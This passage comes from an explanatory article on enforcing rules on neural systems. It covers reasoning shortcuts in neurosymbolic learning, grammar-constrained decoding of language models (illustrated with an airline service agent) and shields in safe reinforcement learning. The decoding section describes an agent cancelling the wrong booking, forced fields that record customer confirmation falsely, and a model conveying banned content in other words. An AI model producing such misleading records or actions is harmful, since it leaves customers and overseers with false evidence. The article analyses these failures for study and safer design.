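The sum can become very long, since 20 yes-or-no facts have more than a million combinations. Software can often shorten it by compiling the rules in advance into a circuit, an arrangement of sums and products that reuses shared parts of the calculation. For some rules even the circuit is too large, and several later systems approximate the sum instead. Other systems use a different kind of layer. CCN+ (2024) enforces rules with fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. PiShield (2024) provides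 layers that guarantee that the output satisfies the constraints for any input, according to *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026).

### Right answers from the wrong symbols

These layers guarantee that an answer is consistent with the network's symbols, but the symbols may not mean what their names suggest. Suppose engineers train the driving network on dashboard pictures labeled only "stop" or "go", because marking every object would cost more. The network could learn to swap two symbols, reporting a pedestrian as a red light and vice versa. It would still stop at the right times and never break the rule. More pictures would not help, even if they covered every combination of lights and pedestrians, because the right and swapped meanings lead to the same answer in every picture. Marconato and colleagues call this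 a reasoning shortcut.

The confusion does not harm the car's decisions while the rule stays the same. But suppose an ambulance uses the same network with a new rule that lets it pass a red light in an emergency if there are no pedestrians. When someone steps into the road, the network outputs a red light and no pedestrian, so the ambulance drives on even though the layer has enforced the new rule exactly as written.

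Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, showed that a network can satisfy a rule without learning what the rule is meant to teach. They trained networks to read handwritten digits without labelling any of the 6s, and instead supplied the rule that an image is a 6 if it looks like a 9 when upside down. A network can satisfy this rule by never calling an upside-down image a 9. In the test, a network trained with semantic loss never called an upside-down 6 a 9, but it also recognised none of the 6s. The researchers' own method, which ties each network output to a single logical statement, recognised 92 percent of them, and an existing system, DeepStochLog, recognised 98 percent. On a second collection of digits, the two methods recognised only 42 and 57 percent of the 6s, respectively.

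The most direct remedy is to label the symbols as well as the answers, for example by marking the pedestrians in the training pictures. In Marconato and colleagues' comparison of ten remedies, this removed all shortcuts from three groups of simpler tasks but not from BDD-OIA, a set of real driving scenes. Labeling only a few typical examples of each symbol gave the same results. Two other remedies also failed on the driving scenes, and the comparison includes no driving-scene results for the remaining six.

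Engineers can also add rules, such as one that a red light and a green light cannot appear together. A network that mistakes pedestrians for red lights will then break the rule on any picture with a pedestrian and a green light. Adding a rule works only if the training data contain such pictures and someone notices which rule is missing.

Takemura, Inoue and Nishino wrote a program that checks whether a set of rules leaves only one possible meaning for each symbol. In one example, a network must match four kinds of image to the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3. The rules require the first and fourth kinds to add up to 3, and likewise the second and third. Eight matchings satisfy both rules. Fixing the first kind as 0 leaves two, and also fixing the second kind as 1 leaves only the intended one. When the program finds several matchings, a companion program adds fixed labels like these until one remains.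 The check is coNP-complete, so every known method can take a very long time in the worst case.

Even when the rules allow only one meaning for each symbol, training may not find it. Takemura and Inoue trained networks on pairs of digits from 0 to 4, starting with four sums: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. Their method and another, NeurASP, each read 41 percent of the digits correctly. Adding 0 + 2 = 2 settles the meaning of every digit, since 0 is already fixed and 2 then determines 3 and 4. With that fifth sum, NeurASP read 97 percent correctly, but Takemura and Inoue's method read only 68 percent and needed two more sums, 0 + 3 = 3 and 0 + 4 = 4, to reach 99.5 percent. Of two other methods tested, semantic loss reached 27 percent with all seven sums, and DeepProbLog stayed at 0.2 percent throughout.

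Where shortcuts remain, engineers can look for symbols to distrust by training several networks until all of them give the right answers, then comparing the symbols behind those answers. If the networks agree about green lights but not about pedestrians or red lights, the engineers know to label pedestrians and red lights next. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, because every network may have learned the same shortcut.

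## What happens when rules filter a language model's next token?

Filtering a language model's next token guarantees the form of its text but can also change the content. This method, called constrained decoding, resembles the layer that removes forbidden combinations of labels and rescales the probabilities of the rest. That layer accounts for every combination at once. But a language model may write thousands of tokens, which allow far too many texts to list, so software removes forbidden tokens and rescales the rest one step at a time. The finished text is valid, but its probability can be very different from what a single rescaling over whole texts would give.

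### How the filter works

Suppose the airline's software accepts two kinds of request, both written in JSON, a common text format for data:

- `{"cancel": "K7Q2MX"}` cancels a booking and refunds it.
- `{"transfer": "wants a manager"}` hands the customer to a human, with a note in free text.

A grammar, which is a set of rules that defines every valid text, can describe both. It can also restrict the booking number to the customer's own bookings. The model then writes the request in a loop:

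1. The model scores every token, and software converts the scores into probabilities.
2. A parser, a program that tracks how far the text has got through the grammar, finds the tokens that could come next.
3. The software sets the probability of every other token to zero.
4. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again, and picks a token.
5. The parser reads the new token, and the loop repeats until the request is complete.

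A model that would normally open with "Sure, I can help" has to start with a brace instead. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) defines the permitted tokens after a text x as

valid(x) = all tokens v for which some further text y makes xvy a complete valid output

Tokens rarely match the units of the grammar. The booking number might take three tokens, "K7", "Q2" and "MX", so a second program, the lexer, tracks half-written units. If the customer also has a booking K7Q9TB, both numbers are still possible after "K7".

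Filtering tokens is hard enforcement, because the model cannot produce a forbidden token whatever its weights are. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer it to customers, according to *Constrained Decoding of Diffusion LLMs with Context-Free Grammars* (Mündler, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025). However, the filter only keeps a valid ending possible, so a model that reaches its length limit first leaves an unfinished request. In tests reported in *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026), filtering raised the share of well-formed outputs from 56 to 92 percent.

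The filter can also slow the model down. *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026) reports that answers to school maths problems took 3.6 to 8.2 times as long with the filter, though faster filtering software exists.

### Why the filter changes the content

A toy model's first token is A with probability 0.9 or B with probability 0.1. After A, the format allows only another A, which the model gives a probability of 0.01. After B, everything is valid. The filter allows both first tokens, so the model still starts with A 90 percent of the time. When it does, the filter removes every option for the second token except A, which raises A's probability from 0.01 to 1, so the output is AA 90 percent of the time.

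The unfiltered model would write AA with probability 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, and something starting with B with probability 0.1. Valid outputs therefore have a total probability of 0.109. If the unfiltered model were run many times and only the valid outputs were kept, about 8 percent of them (0.009/0.109) would be AA.

At the airline, A could stand for a cancellation and B for a transfer to a human. Suppose a customer with one booking asks the agent to cancel a friend's trip. The model gives "cancel" a probability of 0.9, and then gives the friend's booking number 0.99 and the customer's own 0.01. Without the filter, the agent would usually write a request that the software rejects. The filter blocks the friend's number and leaves only the customer's, so the agent cancels the customer's own trip nine times out of ten.

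In an example from *AdapTrack* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), a user of PyTorch 2.0, a machine-learning library, needs a function that finds the rank of a matrix. The model assigns a 57 percent probability to `matrix_rank`, which that version no longer has, 19 percent to its replacement, `linalg.matrix_rank`, and 0.2 percent to `matrix_power`, which does something else. The filter lets the model start with "matrix", because several valid names begin that way, and blocks "rank" only when the model reaches it. By then, "power" is the most likely option left. The filtered model writes `matrix_power` 58 percent of the time and the right function 20 percent of the time.

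### Repairing the probabilities

The exact correction is simple to write down. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) gives it as

p(v | x, valid ending) = p(v | x) × h(xv) / h(x)

where h(x) is the probability that the unfiltered model, continuing from the text x, ends with a valid output. In the toy example, h is 0.01 after A, 1 after B and 0.109 at the start. The corrected probability of A is 0.9 × 0.01 / 0.109, or 8 percent. Ordinary filtering in effect treats h as 1 for any token that has some valid ending, however unlikely.

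Calculating h is hard because it requires adding up the probabilities of every possible continuation. Running the unfiltered model until it produces something valid avoids this calculation and still gives the right probabilities. This would take about nine tries in the toy example, but *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) points out that the number of tries has no limit in general.

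Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) estimate h with a small add-on called SHIM in *The Parser Already Knows*. For each grammar, they run the language model unfiltered 1,000 times and record the state of the parser and lexer at every token, and whether the finished text was valid. A logistic regression or a small neural network uses these records to learn how often each combination of state and next token leads to a valid ending. The software then multiplies the probability of each permitted token by this estimate before rescaling.

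On grammars for logical formulas and database queries, SHIM's full versions brought the outputs 4 to 5 times closer to the model's own distribution over valid outputs than plain filtering did, measured by KL divergence (how much two distributions differ). SHIM took at most 1.25 times as long as plain filtering, while a method that resamples for every request took up to 20 times as long. But SHIM's estimate depends only on what the parser and lexer track. Their state after "cancel" is the same whether the customer asked about their own trip or a friend's, so SHIM would apply the same correction in both conversations.

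AdapTrack lets the software go back and change tokens already picked. Whenever the checker finds invalid continuations, the software recalculates how probable the earlier tokens should have been. In the toy example, the probability of A should drop from 0.9 to 0.083, so the software keeps A with probability 0.083/0.9, or about 9 percent, and otherwise switches to B. Li and colleagues prove that this gives the right relative probabilities among the texts the software has explored. The software treats texts as valid until it explores them, so its output only approximates the full distribution.

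One test of AdapTrack used 419 functions from the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, that have longer names in the second version. When the second version's names were required, Qwen2.5 Coder 7B wrote the right one on its first attempt 7 percent of the time without filtering, 18 percent with ordinary filtering and 55 percent with AdapTrack. On 1,000 real files from GitHub, the figures were 22, 36 and 49 percent. Ordinary filtering clearly improved on no filtering in both tests, even though it distorted the probabilities.

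*GrammarRL* (2026) instead trains the model with the filter switched on and rewards complete outputs, so that the weights adapt to the filter. This loses one advantage of the other repairs, which leave the model unchanged.

### Does filtering make answers worse?

Researchers disagree about whether filtering makes answers worse. In 2024, Tam and colleagues reported that models reasoned less accurately when they had to answer in formats such as JSON, and that stricter formats reduced accuracy more. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) contrasts this result with a later causal analysis, which found no effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

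Reddy, Walker and colleagues put most of the blame on the filter in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (March 2026). They explain this using α, the total probability the model gives to permitted tokens at one step. They measure the filter's effect at that step as log(1/α), which is zero if the model was certain to write a permitted token anyway and grows without limit as α approaches zero. In one example, the model had to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 for x, in a JSON format with room only for the answer. It gave almost no probability to the opening tokens of the JSON, and with the filter on it answered 27, the value of 2x − 1, instead of 14.

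To separate the filter's effect from that of the instructions, one experiment tested six models of 1 to 14 billion parameters (weights) on 500 competition maths problems. The largest model answered 76.0 percent correctly with a plain prompt, 70.8 percent when the prompt also described the JSON format, and 47.6 percent when the filter enforced that format. Across the six models, describing the format lowered accuracy by at most about 5 percentage points, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 9 to 28.

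Lee and colleagues ran a similar comparison in April 2026 and got nearly the opposite result. Across six open-weight models, three reasoning tasks and four formats, asking for the format lowered scores by 3.9 points on average, and adding the filter lowered them by only another 1.6. Three newer commercial models lost little or nothing when asked for a format, but one of them, GPT-5.4 nano, did badly with the filter in formats other than JSON. When it had to answer maths problems in XML, its accuracy fell to 29.5 percent, and it filled the answer field with phrases like "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." The older GPT-5 nano scored 86.7 percent with the same prompt and filter. Lee and colleagues suspect that GPT-5.4 nano's training for structured output concentrated on JSON.

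In October 2026, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, in *Constrained Decoding*, offered a proof that the filter does no harm under certain conditions. If Z₁, Z₂ and so on are the total probabilities of the permitted tokens at each step of writing an answer y, then

P(y with filter) = P(y without filter) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

Each Z is at most 1, so dividing by it can't make a valid answer less probable. The proof assumes the same prompt, the same expected format and the same reasoning before the answer. It also assumes that the format allows the correct answer, and that an answer the software cannot read in that format counts as wrong.

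They tested ten models on school maths, competition maths and a puzzle that asks for the last letters of several names, and reported that filtering maintained or improved accuracy when the prompt and expected format stayed the same. The largest gains came from answers that would otherwise have been unreadable. When Qwen3-8B had to reason inside JSON on the school maths problems, the filter raised its score from 56.7 to 90.9 percent. When it reasoned freely and wrote only the answer in JSON, the filter raised its score only from 89.4 to 91.4 percent.

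More specific rules about the answer also helped. On the name puzzle, requiring valid JSON left Llama3-8B's score unchanged at 53.6 percent, but requiring exactly four letters as well raised it to 71.0 percent. In one such puzzle, a model listed the right letters, a, a, d and y, and then wrote "aaday". With the four-letter rule, it wrote "aady" instead.

### Which assumptions divide the two sides

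Scoring accounts for part of the disagreement. Reddy and colleagues found the 23-point drop for their largest model when they counted correct answers in any format. In their main results, which also require valid JSON, the same model scored 47.0 percent with instructions alone and 47.6 with the filter. If the prompts were the same, the filter did not lower the score by that standard. But Lee and colleagues also counted correct answers in any format and found a much smaller loss, so scoring can't fully explain the disagreement. The two teams used different models, prompts and formats, and their results do not show which of these matters most.

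The proof holds the model's reasoning fixed, which is realistic if the filter starts only at the answer. If the reasoning is part of the JSON, the filter can change it, and the proof no longer applies.

The proof and the distortion are compatible, partly because the two sides compare the filtered model with different things. In the toy example, suppose the right output starts with B. The filtered model writes B 10 percent of the time, the same as the unfiltered model, so filtering has done no harm. But 92 percent of the model's valid outputs start with B, so the filtered model could have done much better. SHIM and AdapTrack are meant to recover that loss.

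The proof is less reassuring for an agent than for a maths test, because its formula also applies to valid wrong answers. Filtering raised AA from 0.9 percent to 90 percent. A wrong answer and an unreadable one both score zero on a test, but at the airline an unreadable request does nothing, while a well-formed wrong one cancels somebody's trip. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) calls this failure "wrong answer, valid schema" and warns that it is a particular concern for models with fewer than 3 billion parameters.

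Both sides support letting the model reason before the filter starts. Lee and colleagues had models answer freely and then rewrite the answer in the required format, which significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in 2. Reddy and colleagues let the model write an unfiltered draft, then filter only the final output, with the draft still in the model's context. This raised their largest model's score from 47.6 to 58.6 percent, still well below the 76.0 percent it reached with a plain prompt. In the four models they checked, 16 to 27 percent of correct drafts became wrong final answers.

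The draft helps by making the required format a more natural continuation, which reweighting would not have done. If every valid output begins with a brace, the brace already has the correct probability of 1, however unnatural it is for the model. The draft's benefit suggests that the airline could let the agent think in ordinary text and switch the filter on when the agent starts to write the request. However, Lee and colleagues caution against applying their results to tool calls, because they tested formats that only affect presentation.

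### Rules for code

A grammar can check that a program has matching brackets but not that its variables exist. To check variables, the parser has to keep a record of what the program has already defined. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (Li, Rahili and Zhao, 2025) describes such a parser for sLua, a simplified version of the programming language Lua with a declared type, such as number or text, for every variable. Where the program needs a piece of text, the parser looks up the available variables and functions and permits only those that can lead to one. It uses a tree of small parsers, with one branch for each way the program could continue, and removes the branches that the next piece of code rules out.

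Checking every possible next token against such rules would be slow, so the software draws a token from the model's distribution, checks it, and draws another only if it fails. Modern models usually write valid code, so the first draw is often enough. This method was more than three times as fast as listing every permitted token at each step.

The researchers used the method to generate new rules for a video game while it was running, with no programmer to fix mistakes. By restricting the language further and designing the game's functions carefully, they could guarantee that every script would finish without an error, but not that it would be what a player or designer wanted.

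Richer rules also leave more room for errors in the checker. Li, Li and colleagues tested AdapTrack with a type checker for the language TypeScript. On short programming problems, StarCoder2 7B solved 56.7 percent on its first attempt without the checker, 52.1 percent with ordinary filtering and 54.4 percent with AdapTrack. The model always took its top-scoring token in this test, so any correct program that the checker accepted would have been left unchanged. The researchers therefore attribute the loss to limitations of the checker, which wrongly blocked valid code. Nguyen and colleagues' proof assumes that the rules allow the correct answer, and these errors break that assumption.

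Diffusion language models fill in tokens in any order rather than from left to right, so the filter has to check whether a text with gaps can still become valid. Given `int □ () { □ 2; }`, where the boxes are gaps, it can accept `foo` in the first gap but not `foo()`, which would leave two pairs of parentheses. Mündler and colleagues show how to do this check for any context-free grammar, the kind that describes JSON and the syntax of most programming languages. Their filter increased how often programs worked correctly by up to 7 percent, and the running time less than doubled on average.

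Diffusion language models may need the filter more when they sample at random. According to *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026), Dream-7B got 63.9 percent of JSON tool calls right when it always took the most likely token, but only 22.3 percent when it sampled. Filtering recovered most of that loss.

### What a well-formed request leaves open

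A format rule cannot check whether the information in a request is true. A grammar can require the reason for cancelling to be "health", "weather" or "other", but the model can still write "health" for a customer who has changed their mind.

A language model can still express the meaning of a banned word by using other words. Nguyen and colleagues asked models to classify film reviews as positive or negative, with a filter that blocked both of those words and allowed only ten alternatives, such as "enjoyable" and "disappointing". Qwen3-4B still classified 83.4 percent of the reviews correctly, down from 92.6 percent. The researchers see this as promising for filtering prohibited content, since the models stayed useful without the banned words. However, a model that must not reveal something could also reveal it in words that nobody thought to ban.

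Designers can enforce some permissions through the grammar by building a new grammar for each conversation. If the grammar lists only the bookings that are refundable according to the airline's records, the model cannot generate a request to cancel any others. This works for facts that the airline has on file before the model starts writing, but not for what the customer says during the conversation.

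A strict format can produce false evidence that the agent followed a rule. Suppose every cancellation request must include a field called `customer_confirmed`, and the grammar accepts only `true`. The filter sets the probability of `false` to zero, so every cancellation request records a confirmation, whether or not the customer gave one. Allowing both values would let the software refuse requests marked `false`, but the model could still write `true` when the customer hadn't confirmed, so a separate check would have to examine the conversation.

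## How does a shield work out which actions are safe?

A shield uses a world model, a formal description of how the environment responds to actions, to check what each action could lead to. Similarly, a grammar filter permits a token only if the text can still be completed validly. Actions are harder to check because their outcomes also depend on things the system doesn't control. For example, a drone controls its rotors but not the wind, so an action is safe only if the drone can avoid danger afterwards without relying on favorable wind.

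Researchers have developed shields mainly for reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually learns to choose actions that bring more reward. The agent has to try bad actions to learn that they are bad, which is harmless in a computer game but not in a real aircraft. A shield is a program that removes or replaces unsafe actions, both during training and afterwards. Software computes the shield from a specification and a world model without examining the agent's neural network, so its safety guarantee doesn't depend on how much the agent has learned.

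### Offering safe actions or correcting unsafe ones

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to connect a shield to an agent. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-shield lets the agent choose any action and replaces it only if it is unsafe.

Pre-shielding leaves the final decision to the agent, but it needs a training algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions, as versions of several common algorithms do. Post-shielding is easier to add and works even on an agent that has finished training. However, it can slow learning, partly because the training algorithm may credit a reward to the wrong action. Suppose a drone chooses to fly east into a building, and the shield sends it north instead, towards its goal. If the algorithm credits the reward to "east", the drone learns to fly at the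 building. Könighofer and colleagues advise crediting the action that the shield chose.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017), an early paper on the method, describes two ways to treat an action that the shield replaces. Training can either punish the action or give it the same reward as its replacement. Neither guarantees that the trained agent will stop choosing unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training. The agent can also rank several actions, and the shield then executes the highest-ranked safe one.

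### Treating the environment as an opponent

For an absolute guarantee, the algorithm treats the environment as an opponent that always makes the worst possible move. The world model lists the possible states and, for each action in each state, every way the environment could respond. The algorithm then works backwards from harm:

1. It marks every unsafe state, such as a drone being inside a building.
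2. It marks every other state in which each available action has at least one possible response that leads to a marked state.
3. It repeats the second step until no new states qualify.

If D₀ is the set of unsafe states, each round computes

Dₖ₊₁ = Dₖ ∪ {s : for every action in s, some response leads into Dₖ}

The states left unmarked form the safe set. The shield permits an action in one of these states only if every possible response leads to another state in the set. At least one such action always exists, because otherwise the algorithm would have marked the state. An agent that starts in the safe set can therefore stay there forever. Computing time grows only in proportion to the size of the world model.

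Könighofer and colleagues illustrate the algorithm with a delivery drone on a grid, with columns numbered from west to east and rows lettered from south to north. When the drone tries to move north or east, a southwest wind can push it northeast instead. A building stands in column 5. Their diagram of the drone's moves shows only north and east.

The first round marks cell 4A, next to the building. Flying north from there could take the drone to 5B, and flying east would take it to 5A or 5B, both of which are inside the building. The second round marks 3A, because the wind can carry the drone from there to 4B, which is as dangerous as 4A. The third marks 2A, because the wind could push the drone from there through 3B and 4C into the building. At 2A the drone is still three columns away, so a check that looked only one move ahead would miss the danger.

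Alshiekh and colleagues apply the same method to a 100-litre water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, users draw off 0 to 1 litre a second, and the valve must hold each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. The shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. From 93 litres, three seconds of maximum inflow with no outflow would bring the tank to 99 litres, but from 94 it would reach the 100-litre limit. The method derives the 93-litre threshold automatically from the specification and the world model. The calculation took less than a second and covered 602 states, because the shield has to track the valve's recent settings as well as the water level.

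The researchers also tested shields in two grid worlds, a driving simulation and the Atari game Seaquest. In the driving simulation, the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training, while the car trained with a shield never crashed and learned faster. In Seaquest, the shield made a submarine surface before its oxygen ran out, and the score was about the same with and without the shield. Computing the grid-world and driving shields took two seconds or less. These were small problems with simple rules, but the results showed that a shield need not make an agent worse at its task.

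### Allowing some risk

An opponent that can do anything may leave the agent with no safe action. If other drones can swerve at any moment, the only way to rule out a collision may be to stay on the ground. A probabilistic shield instead uses a world model that gives each response a probability, and permits actions whose risk is below a chosen threshold. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of taking action a in state s as

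risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′, h − 1), over all possible next states s′

Here P is the probability of each next state, and h is the time horizon, the number of steps the calculation covers. V is the lowest probability of harm the agent could achieve over the remaining steps.

The horizon matters because small risks accumulate. A 0.1 percent crash risk per action comes to about 2 percent over 20 steps but 63 percent over 1,000. With no time limit, a crash is almost certain, so the shield would have to be nearly as strict as one with an absolute guarantee. Könighofer and colleagues suggest setting the horizon to the length of the mission, the battery life or the time that a safety procedure takes. A horizon can also be too short. If a car needs five steps to stop, a shield that calculates only three steps ahead may let it drive towards a cliff until it can no longer stop in time.

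In one of their experiments, a drone had to deliver a package past buildings, with a 5 percent chance at each step that the wind would displace it. The shields calculated risk over the next 20 steps. With no shield, the drone learned the shortest path, through a narrow gap between buildings. With a risk threshold of 3 or 5 percent, it still flew between the buildings but slightly further from the walls. With a threshold of zero, it flew all the way round them. Lower thresholds led to fewer crashes during training, but the drones that could take some risk learned faster and earned more reward than those with no shield or a zero-risk shield.

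### How should a shield spend the allowed risk?

A threshold on each action does not limit the risk of the whole mission. Könighofer and colleagues show this with a four-step task in which the agent chooses between a safe action, A, and an action with a 10 percent chance of disaster, B. The specification allows a total risk of 10 percent, so the agent may take B once.

Their shield permits an action if the agent could still meet the limit by acting as safely as possible from then on. At the first step, it permits B, because B followed by three As has a total risk of 10 percent. If the agent survives, the shield repeats the calculation from the new state without counting the risk already taken, so it permits B again. Taking B twice gives a total risk of 1 − 0.9², or 19 percent, and taking it four times gives 34 percent.

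The shield could instead refuse B to an agent that has already taken it. Könighofer and colleagues argue that such designs tend to be overcautious and hard to compute, and that they restrict an agent for past risks even when nothing went wrong. Forbidding B altogether would also work in this task, but in others the same approach would block every action. They therefore accept that their shield can exceed the limit. This is reasonable for making training safer, but a regulator who hears "at most 10 percent" would probably expect the limit to apply to the whole flight.

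Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, looked for shields that do keep the total within the limit, and proved that these must sometimes block an agent that was safe all along. Suppose a coin toss sends an agent to one of two rooms, each with a safe door and a deadly one, and the specification allows a 50 percent risk of death. An agent that would choose the deadly door in only one of the rooms meets the limit, but an agent that would choose it in both is certain to die. When an agent in the left room chooses the deadly door, the shield cannot tell what it would have done in the right room. To prevent certain death, the shield must therefore block the deadly door in at least one room, which also blocks an agent that would choose the deadly door only in that room and so meets the limit.

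A shield therefore has to make assumptions about what the agent would have done elsewhere. Heck and colleagues' optimistic shield assumes the agent would have acted as safely as possible, so the total risk can exceed the limit. Their pessimistic shield assumes the agent would have acted as dangerously as possible, and in their tests it blocked as much as a shield that allows no avoidable risk. A third design starts strict and goes through a log of the agent's past decisions. It permits each one only if the total risk would stay within the limit even for the riskiest agent that the shield would then allow.

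The researchers compared shields on a simulated delivery drone that chased reward and ignored safety, with a limit of 20 percent on the risk of a crash:

| Shield | Risk of a crash | Share of actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 100% |
| Blocks all avoidable risk | 0% | 20.7% |
| Limits the added risk of each action | 24.0% | about 100% |
| Built from logs, remembers past choices | 20.0% | 65.6% |
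| Built from logs, no memory | 5.4% | 23.9% |

The shield that limited each action separately let the drone exceed the limit. The shield with memory used the whole allowance and permitted far more than the other safe shields, but on a power-management task, the shield without memory sometimes permitted more.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of the two rooms by having the agent divide up the risk in advance. The shield tracks a violation budget, the probability of harm that the agent may still incur. Before each step, the agent assigns a budget to every possible next state, and the average, weighted by probability, may not exceed the current budget. Before the coin toss, the agent could assign 100 percent to the left room and 0 percent to the right, which averages 50 percent. The shield would then permit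 the deadly door in the left room and block the one in the right. In the four-step task, taking B uses up the whole 10 percent, so the shield blocks B from then on. With the assigned budgets as extra information, the shield can permit every safe strategy and no unsafe one. This does not contradict Heck and colleagues' proof, which covers shields that use only the record of what the agent has done.

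### Positions and speeds instead of a grid

Real machines move through continuous space, where the algorithm cannot list every state. In *Uppaal Coshy*, Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2025) divide the space into small cells and treat each cell as a state. In one example, a player must keep a ball bouncing by hitting it when it is at least four metres up. They divided the ball's speed and height into 1,430,000 cells, and their software computed a shield in 218 seconds. Merging neighbouring cells with the same permitted actions then reduced the shield to 2,972 regions, small enough that a cheap onboard computer could realistically use it.

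An agent trained only to save effort never hit the ball, which came to rest in all 10,000 simulated runs. With the shield, an agent trained for the same goal hit the ball about 35 times in two minutes and kept it bouncing in all 10,000 runs. From these results, the shielded agent's failure rate is below about 0.05 percent, with 99 percent confidence. This is strong evidence but not a proof, because the software works out where each cell can lead by simulating from a few starting points and could miss a rare path to failure.

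Larger cells would save computing time, but a single cell can then cover states that need different actions, which can make the shield stricter or leave it with no safe action. Changing the coordinates helped more. When the researchers described the ball by its energy and speed instead of its height and speed, 1,300 cells were enough, and the computation took five seconds.

In *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024) write collision rules directly as formulas about distances and angles, so they don't need cells. They tested a simulated robot that had to find its way past unfamiliar obstacles using lidar, a sensor that measures distance with light. To create a dangerous agent, they hid the lidar readings from a trained agent, which then collided in 78 percent of runs and reached its goal in 22 percent. Adding a shield with access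 to the lidar readings cut collisions to zero but raised successes only to 40 percent, because the robot often moved back and forth until time ran out.

Two additions helped the robot make progress. A rule against repeating the same action in the same place raised the success rate to 47 percent, and choosing the safe turn closest to the one the agent wanted raised it to 69 percent. Collisions came back in about 1 percent of runs, because the lidar measures distance in only a limited number of directions and can miss an obstacle between them. The researchers say more sensors would prevent this.

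### When no safe action exists

A shield cannot choose a safe action if there isn't one. This can happen when the specification is too strict or an unexpected event has pushed the agent out of the safe set. Könighofer and colleagues recommend lowering the safety requirements where possible and giving the shield a fallback, such as braking, landing or taking the least risky action available. Switching to a separate backup controller is another option. These measures keep the system running, but the original guarantee no longer holds.

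Kim and colleagues instead check before deployment that the rules leave a safe action in every situation. This is useful for their rule against repetition, because each forbidden repeat leaves the robot with fewer options. One version of the rule caused no trouble in 500 test runs, but the check proved that the robot could still run out of permitted actions.

### When the world model grows too large

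Each detail added to the world model multiplies the number of states. One drone on a grid of 100 by 100 cells has 10,000 possible positions, two drones have 100 million combinations of positions, and three have a trillion. An algorithm whose running time is proportional to the number of states soon becomes too slow.

Könighofer and colleagues reply that a shield needs only the details that affect safety. For example, a delivery drone's shield can leave the temperature and the destination out of its world model, even though the agent may need both. They report that current methods can handle billions of states but concede that real applications may need far more. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) splits the problem into smaller world models that share information, so that computers can work on them in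 parallel.

Someone still has to write the world model. Pranger and Könighofer say that shields have seen little use in reinforcement learning research because engineers lacked convenient software and few of them know the modelling languages. Their Python library addresses the lack of software, but it generates world models automatically only for a family of small grid worlds. Writing a model by hand is manageable for a water tank but harder for the airline's service agent, whose customers can type anything.

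### When the world model is wrong

A shield's guarantee holds only if the world model is right about everything that affects safety. If the water tank's valve could let in 3 litres a second instead of 2, opening it at 93 litres could bring the level to 102, and the tank would overflow even though the shield worked as designed. The shield also depends on correct information about the current state. Könighofer and colleagues give the example of a vision system misidentifying an object, an error that a shield cannot prevent.

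Alshiekh and colleagues call this dependence the main downside of their method but argue that it is unavoidable, because if the safety of an action depends on the situation, something has to specify which actions are safe in which situations. They add that the world model can be rough, as long as it errs on the side of caution. The tank's world model, for instance, needs only upper and lower limits on the flow of water.

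A rough world model is harder to justify when the shield relies on probabilities estimated from data. If a drone makes a manoeuvre 100 times without crashing, the simplest estimate of the crash risk is zero, but a 95 percent confidence interval extends to 3.6 percent. After 10,000 trials without a crash, it extends to only 0.04 percent. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues calculate such an interval for every uncertain probability and build the shield for the worst values within them. They can be 95 percent confident that all the intervals contain the true probabilities, and if they do, the shield keeps the risk within the limit.

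They tested this on media streaming, a grid world and a version of Pac-Man, with up to 20,000 samples for each action in each state. When data were scarce, shields built from simple estimates often exceeded the risk limit, while the cautious shields stayed within it. The measurements are fairly coarse, with three training runs per setting and 15 test episodes for each, so the proof supports the method better than the experiments do. With few samples, caution also reduced the agents' reward, and in one version of Pac-Man the intervals were at first so wide that no shield could meet the limit. The researchers collected their samples in a simulator, where crashes do no harm.

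The data can also come from the agent's own experience. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, 2026) starts with a strict shield and relaxes it as the agent explores and the estimates improve. This method requires knowing in advance which states can follow which, but not how likely each transition is.

Other researchers do without a complete world model by training a network to estimate risk. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) train one to estimate the probability that a whole sequence of actions will finish safely. On simulated navigation tasks, their agents were considerably safer during training than agents with a shield that checked one step ahead, and performed equally well. *ProSh* (2025) offers a formal guarantee that depends only on the accuracy of its learned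 risk estimate. But nobody can be sure that a learned estimate is accurate in situations the network wasn't trained on, so these shields bring back some of the uncertainty that a shield is supposed to remove.

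## When should a backup controller take over from a neural one?

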